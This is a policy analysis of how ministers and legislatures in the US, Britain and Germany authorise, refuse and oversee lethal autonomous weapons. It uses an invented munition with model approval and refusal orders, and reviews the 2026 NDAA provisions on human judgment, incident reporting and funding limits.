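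That may be a good outcome if the conditions are strict and the approval really ends, but it is a bad one if "interim" approvals keep being renewed because the system is already on the base and nobody wants to remove it. Vincent reports that under the corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's top lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. This is a smaller concern, but it means the organisation most interested in speed handles the reviews before those lawyers receive them.

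The task force can judge how strong the effect is because it receives every refusal. If refusals nearly disappear while accidents increase, the pressure is too great. A simpler protection is to use the same form for approvals and refusals. Either way, the official signs their reasons, names the harm they are accepting and states what would change their mind.

### When a software update reopens the decision

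The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review for a substantially modified weapon, but a brigade in the field needs a quicker rule for deciding whether its permission still holds. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum sets one for safety reviews. The services may not repeat a review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This prevents a lot of wasted work, but somebody has to decide what is material, and the engineers who wrote an update are likely to think it harmless.

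For the Lapwing, an update should suspend the permission if it could change which vehicles the munition attacks, when it aborts, or how people can stop it. A new classifier would suspend the permission even if its error rate were the same, but a larger font on the map display normally wouldn't. Suppose the old and new versions each mistake 100 of the same 10,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, but only 40 vehicles are in both groups. The error rate is still 1 per cent, but the new version misclassifies 60 vehicles that the old one got right, and they might all be minibuses. Testers should therefore give the minister a list of the vehicles whose classification changed.

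Some changes can go ahead at once, such as an update that only raises the attack threshold, because the weapon will then attack only vehicles that it would also have attacked at the old setting. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, even when it is meant to make the weapon less likely to attack. While the minister considers an update, crews can keep using the old version, unless the update is meant to correct a dangerous fault, in which case they should stop using the autonomous mode.

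### A model authorisation

This invented order grants the request in the model briefing, with tighter terms than the chief of defence recommended.

**Lapwing: permission for 6th Brigade to use the autonomous mode**

1. **Permission.** 6th Brigade may use the autonomous mode in the northern strip from 06:00 on Friday. Anything this order doesn't permit is forbidden.
2. **Reason and accepted risk.** The aim is to close the enemy's supply road when jamming cuts the link. The minister accepts that up to two attacks in 200 may hit civilian vehicles.
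3. **Area and time.** Crews may mark up to 4 square kilometres for each munition, at least 2 kilometres from any inhabited building on map 4. They may launch only in daylight without snow, for flights of up to 20 minutes.
4. **Targets.** Tracked military vehicles and the truck types in annex A. No emergency widens this list.
5. **Numbers.** 200 munitions in all, in batches of five. A person must see what each batch hit before the next one leaves.
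6. **Civilians.** A drone must survey the marked area within the hour before launch. Crews don't launch if civilian vehicles outnumber military ones, or if they see a bus or an ambulance.
7. **Communications.** Crews use the confirmation mode whenever the link works. They need a working telephone line to brigade headquarters before any launch.
8. **Who decides.** Only the brigade commander or the deputy commander may approve a batch. Any soldier who sees a breach of this order may halt launches.
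9. **Records.** Crews log the software version, marked area, survey pictures, time and approving officer, including for launches they call off.
10. **Suspension.** Launches stop after a strike on a civilian vehicle, if a munition leaves its area, if two munitions can't be accounted for, or if an update changes any result on the fixed test pictures. Only the minister may restart them.
11. **Expiry.** The permission and the unlock codes lapse after three days unless the intelligence chief confirms the traffic estimate in writing. Both end after 14 days, and nobody may extend them without the minister's signature.

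### The same request refused

A refusal based on risk, like the American decision not to field the LOCAAS munition, is more useful if it also states what would make the risk acceptable. This version is a refusal to deploy the autonomous mode to the strip.

**Lapwing: refusal to deploy the autonomous mode with 6th Brigade**

1. **Decision.** The autonomous mode stays locked. The brigade may keep using the confirmation mode.
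2. **Reasons.** Nobody has tested the software on local farm machinery. The minister's advisers disagree about whether civilians will stay away, and if they return, about one attack in three could hit a civilian vehicle. Pictures may arrive a day late, so the brigade might not discover this in time.
3. **Accepted cost.** The enemy can use much of the supply road whenever jamming cuts the link. The minister accepts that this may cost soldiers' lives.
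4. **Meanwhile.** The army will send the brigade more fibre-optic drones, which can reach half the strip.
5. **What would change the answer.** The minister would need to see all of the following: a test on 300 different local farm vehicles without a false alarm, ten days of surveys in which at least two-thirds of the vehicles are military, and a trial under jamming in which pictures of each strike arrive within two hours. More flights over the desert range would make no difference.
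6. **Next review.** The minister will reconsider in three weeks, when the farm-vehicle tests should be complete, or within a day if the brigade commander reports that the front may not hold.

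## What legislatures are told and can refuse

Members of a legislature can refuse to fund a weapon like the Lapwing, forbid some of its uses by law, question the people responsible and, in some countries, vote on whether the unit that has it goes abroad. They don't sign the approvals for the weapon, and they can't order a commander to stop launching it. They can make little use of the powers they do have if nobody tells them that the weapon has an autonomous mode.

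### Three duties to inform Congress

American law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about three things, which the Congressional Research Service lists in its primer.

Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, describing the change and explaining the reasons. The update to the directive that the White House ordered is now overdue. If the department has changed the directive without publishing the new version, the committees should know already, or will within 30 days of the change. A committee member could find out with a phone call whether the directive has changed, while outsiders can only guess.

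The act for fiscal year 2025 (section 1066) requires a comprehensive annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 (section 1061) requires notice of any waiver under the directive. A waiver lets the deputy secretary's signature replace the approval of three senior officials, so waivers are probably the individual cases Congress most needs to hear about.

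Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the yearly reports have arrived, because they go to the committees and not to the public. The March 2026 primer describes the duty to report but mentions no delivered report. According to the primer, senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons or was developing them. The department could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers each year without revealing anything about a particular weapon, and those counts alone would show whether the senior review ever refuses anything.

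Under these duties, Congress mostly learns of decisions after officials have made them. If the three approvers released the Lapwing to the forces in January, the yearly report might reach the committees after the munition had been in use for months. If a programme office wrongly treats its weapon as exempt, there is no senior approval or waiver to report. The duties also do not clearly cover a decision that a software update is too small to need a new review.

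Congress has a crude way to enforce its requests: withholding officials' travel money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds many such restrictions in this year's Senate defence bill, including one that would limit travel funds until the secretary reports on how the department buys software. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) includes two limits on travel by the under secretary for research and engineering, who is one of the Lapwing's approvers. A delay in the autonomous weapons report would not automatically trigger a similar limit, but a committee could add one in a sentence.

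Reports also go unread. Field notes that another provision in this year's drafts would abolish roughly 40 reporting requirements. A yearly report on autonomous weapons is worth keeping only if a committee staffer reads it and asks about any changes.

### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, when it voted 18 to 9 for a draft of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The draft would put the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reports.

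The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it some content. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), this means being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the weapon's use of force, to ensure that it complies with the law, and to understand the situation in which they are using it. The Arms Control Association lists the features that a weapon would need:

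- a way for operators to supervise it, and enough data for them to do so
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The Lapwing's autonomous mode would have trouble with all four. The draft doesn't clearly settle whether a call-off button and a video link are enough if jamming disables both. The word "controllable" in the president's June memorandum leaves the same question open.

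The record-keeping rule may be harder to avoid by argument. An attack destroys the Lapwing's recording, so the manufacturer might have to add a recorder that survives, or have each munition send its last picture to another one nearby. Either change would cost money, but it would also help a minister learn what the munitions hit.

The department would have to sort its autonomous weapons and targeting software into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgment, and teach operators to question and override the software's recommendations. It would also have to set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be the most useful, because a Lapwing that dives at a grain lorry and misses reveals the same fault as one that hits, with much less harm. But a law can't easily convince crews that they won't be punished for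 reporting them.

### The prohibitions

The Senate text would forbid using autonomous weapons and AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. It would also forbid using them to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association finds the protection for people in the United States less specific than in rival bills.

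The nuclear rule is the clearest, because a person either decided to launch or didn't. It still allows software to influence that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that ban out.

The rule on lethal force is less firm than it sounds, because it depends on the word "appropriate", which the department has always treated as flexible. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that using the word without defining it, as a similar bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin does, leaves a loophole that could make the law meaningless. The committee's list of features partly addresses this, but the officials who approve the Lapwing would probably still decide for themselves how much judgment is appropriate, and Congress would learn of their decision afterwards.

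Slotkin's bill would allow the defence secretary to waive the rule on lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances", provided the weapon makes no more errors than a trained person doing similar work. The committee's version has no waiver, which makes it stricter, but it also drops the useful comparison of error rates. Just Security reports that in early tests the Pentagon's Maven targeting software identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Software with that record would have failed Slotkin's test. Passing the test would show only that a weapon was no worse than people, and a minister might reasonably want neither people nor software to attack trucks in a busy farming district.

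### How the House bill differs

The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports. The bill leaves more of the rules on autonomous weapons for the department to write.

| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Puts its review process into law | Orders the department to update it and lists subjects to cover |
| Human judgment | Defines it partly, through supervision, intervention and records | Requires the update to deal with human responsibility and intervention |
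| Incidents | A repository for autonomous weapons and military AI | A reporting programme for faults and weaknesses in AI systems |
| Software that recommends targets | Covers AI used in targeting | Requires the update to cover software that influences decisions to use force |

The two incident systems would cover different incidents. MeriTalk describes the House programme as covering AI from development and purchase to operation, so it would include a security flaw in the Lapwing that an engineer found before any soldier used it. The Senate's repository covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI. Harpy, which needs no AI, could hit the wrong radar without the incident falling under the House programme. The two systems don't conflict, so a final act could include both.

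### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

None of this was law on 5 December 2026, and the dispute holding it up had little to do with autonomy. On 14 July a motion to start debating the Senate's bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the overall level of spending. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a joint text in September anyway. A law firm's summary in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists seven major issues still to resolve, among them foreign shipyards and the department's name. Autonomous weapons are not on the list, perhaps because the negotiators disagreed little about them or because other subjects mattered more.

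On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large bill that would keep the government open after 11 December and might also include the defence act. He said the text might come out over the weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Until it does, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure which autonomy provisions have survived.

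If the committee's provisions are dropped, they may soon return. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Jack Reed will chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed and Chris Coons wrote the bill on which the committee based most of its text.

### Refusing money

Congress can also shape a weapon by deciding whether to pay for it. A Senate spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration had wanted a further $53.6 billion for drone production through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which would let a united majority pay for a very large fleet without votes from the other party.

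Members can learn little from sums of this size about what the weapons do. The Lapwing might cost almost the same with both modes as with only the confirmation mode, and both versions might appear on the same budget line. A member who wants to refuse only the autonomous mode has to write that restriction into the bill.

The wording of such a limit matters, as the argument over Iran shows. Democratic senators proposed to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran while still paying to protect American forces and escort ships. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called the limit "a fiction" because the administration had classified all its actions as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, thought the version he had seen was carefully drafted. Officials could get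 around a ban on paying for "autonomous attacks" in a similar way, by saying that the crew that marks an area chooses the targets. They would have much less room to reinterpret a ban that said "No money may be used to unlock the Lapwing's second mode".

The Pentagon wants Congress to give its planned Autonomous Warfare Command special powers over buying equipment, but support for the command looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent reports that, if no legislation comes, the project's leaders wrote that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Members who oppose the command would therefore have to prohibit it or deny it money, because declining to pass the legislation would not stop it.

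### Britain: questions without a vote

British MPs have fewer formal powers over weapons. The House of Commons approves defence spending in very large blocks, and the government can send forces abroad without its approval. Since the Iraq war of 2003, governments have generally accepted that the Commons should debate a major deployment first, except in an emergency. In 2013 MPs voted 285 to 272 against possible strikes on Syria, and David Cameron's government did not carry them out. In 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria and answered to the Commons two days later. The convention has some force, but the prime minister decides when it applies, and it covers the operation rather than the weapons used.

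The most thorough parliamentary work on autonomous weapons has come from the House of Lords, whose members are not elected. A special committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout the weapons' life, and seek an international ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It also asked that Parliament get enough information and time to examine the policy before events overtook it, and warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

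An inquiry can press a government to define autonomous weapons but can't force it to. The Ministry of Defence told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The committee replied, in effect, that a government can hardly have a policy on something it won't define, and it offered definitions of its own. In its February 2024 response, the government still declined to adopt one. It restated its existing policy commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

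The Lords debated the report that April, and in November the ministry published its detailed rules for military AI. Those rules assign responsibility within the ministry and give Parliament no vote on a weapon. The committee could not compel anything, but it got the government to put its reasons in writing, where later members can test them. A parliamentary question works the same way on a smaller scale. Luke Pollard's recent answer about human involvement is not legally binding, but a minister who later approves the Lapwing's second mode would have to explain how the approval fits that answer.

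### Germany: a vote on the mission

German governments need the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before they send troops on an armed mission abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the planned duration and the expected cost. Members can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. In an emergency the government may send troops first, but it must then request consent without delay.

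The request resembles a good authorisation for a weapon because it specifies an area, numbers and an end date, but the law doesn't require it to address autonomy. The "capabilities" it lists are normally broad headings such as reconnaissance, transport or medical care. A government could send a weapon like the Lapwing under reconnaissance and force protection, and comply with the law without telling members that the weapon can choose its own targets. Because members can't amend the text, a group that wanted to exclude the autonomous mode would have to negotiate with ministers before the request arrived.

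The Bundestag has more influence over kinds of weapons when it votes on money than when it votes on missions, because the defence ministry has long submitted contracts above €25 million to the budget committee. Germany argued for years about whether to arm the Heron drones it leased from Israel. The Social Democrats, then the junior party in government, withheld their agreement in December 2020, and the committee released money for missiles in April 2022. Members spent much of that argument on whether armed drones would lead to autonomous ones, which they could do because the weapon itself was on the agenda, as it rarely is in a debate about a mission.

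The Bundestag has never rejected a government's request to send troops, but its vote probably still affects what the government requests. Ministers know roughly what their own members will accept and write the request accordingly, much as American planners in 2003 redesigned strikes to stay below the threshold for political approval. But ministers only adjust a request on points that members are likely to notice.

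### Whether legislators should approve a weapon first

The case for a legislative vote before an autonomous weapon is fielded rests more on consent than on expertise. Legislators can decide whether the country should own a weapon that sometimes kills civilians by mistake with nobody watching, and they answer to the people who live with that decision. Hundreds of members who have read a two-page summary won't find a fault that the testers missed. A vote also makes ministers explain the weapon in public, or at least to a committee, and it still stands after the official who asked for it has left. The June 2026 memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI but, as Small Wars Journal points out, doesn't specify who would conduct it, and a legislature is an obvious candidate.

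Secrecy is a serious objection to debating some details openly. An enemy who learned which paint patterns fool the Lapwing would use them. It would gain much less from learning that the weapon exists, that it can attack without confirmation, or how many times officials have waived the review. American law already covers a harder case, covert operations. The president must report them to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. Those eight are a weak check because they can't discuss what they have heard, even with their own staff, so the limited report suits a technical secret better than a whole policy.

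Speed is a better argument against a vote on each attack than against a vote on each weapon. Developing the Lapwing takes years, so waiting a few weeks for a committee would rarely matter. But legislatures can take much longer. This year's Senate bill stalled in July over Iran and a spending total, and every rule on autonomous weapons stalled with it. If each new weapon needed an act of Congress, a dispute about shipyards could delay a useful one by a year. Statutes can also become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months later, and most laws take longer than that to amend.

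A shortage of technical staff limits how well members can use the information they receive. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a member's defence adviser may cover everything from shipbuilding to military housing. The Government Accountability Office fills part of the gap and has surveyed ten military AI projects. A committee can also call the chief tester as a witness. Members can ask the testers the same questions an approver would, but may need expert help to judge whether the answers are honest.

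A vote also has a political drawback. Members who have approved a weapon share the blame for it, and may be slower to investigate when it kills the wrong people. A legislature that learns of the weapon only afterwards is freer to criticise, but has less chance to prevent anything.

As a compromise, Reed and Coons's bill would exempt some weapons from its legal and review requirements if the defence secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and people supervised them continuously. Congress would also have to receive notice of the intended use and not object. The Lapwing's second mode couldn't qualify, because nobody can supervise it under jamming. Giving Congress notice and a chance to object could still work for other weapons, and could add a check to the normal review instead of replacing it.

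The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress gets advance notice of large arms sales and can pass resolutions against them, but when it did so in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions and they failed. Advance notice of an autonomous weapon still lets members ask questions, hold a hearing or threaten to cut the next budget before the weapon reaches the troops.

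For the Lapwing, Congress might require 30 days' notice before fielding. The notice would include the operating limits, the largest number of wrong engagements the tests allow, and any dissent from the test office. The technical annex could stay secret. The committees would receive a second notice if a minister or commander wanted to use the autonomous mode in a type of terrain the first notice didn't cover. In an emergency, the department could field the munition at once and send the notice within days, but the permission would lapse after a fixed period unless officials completed the normal review.
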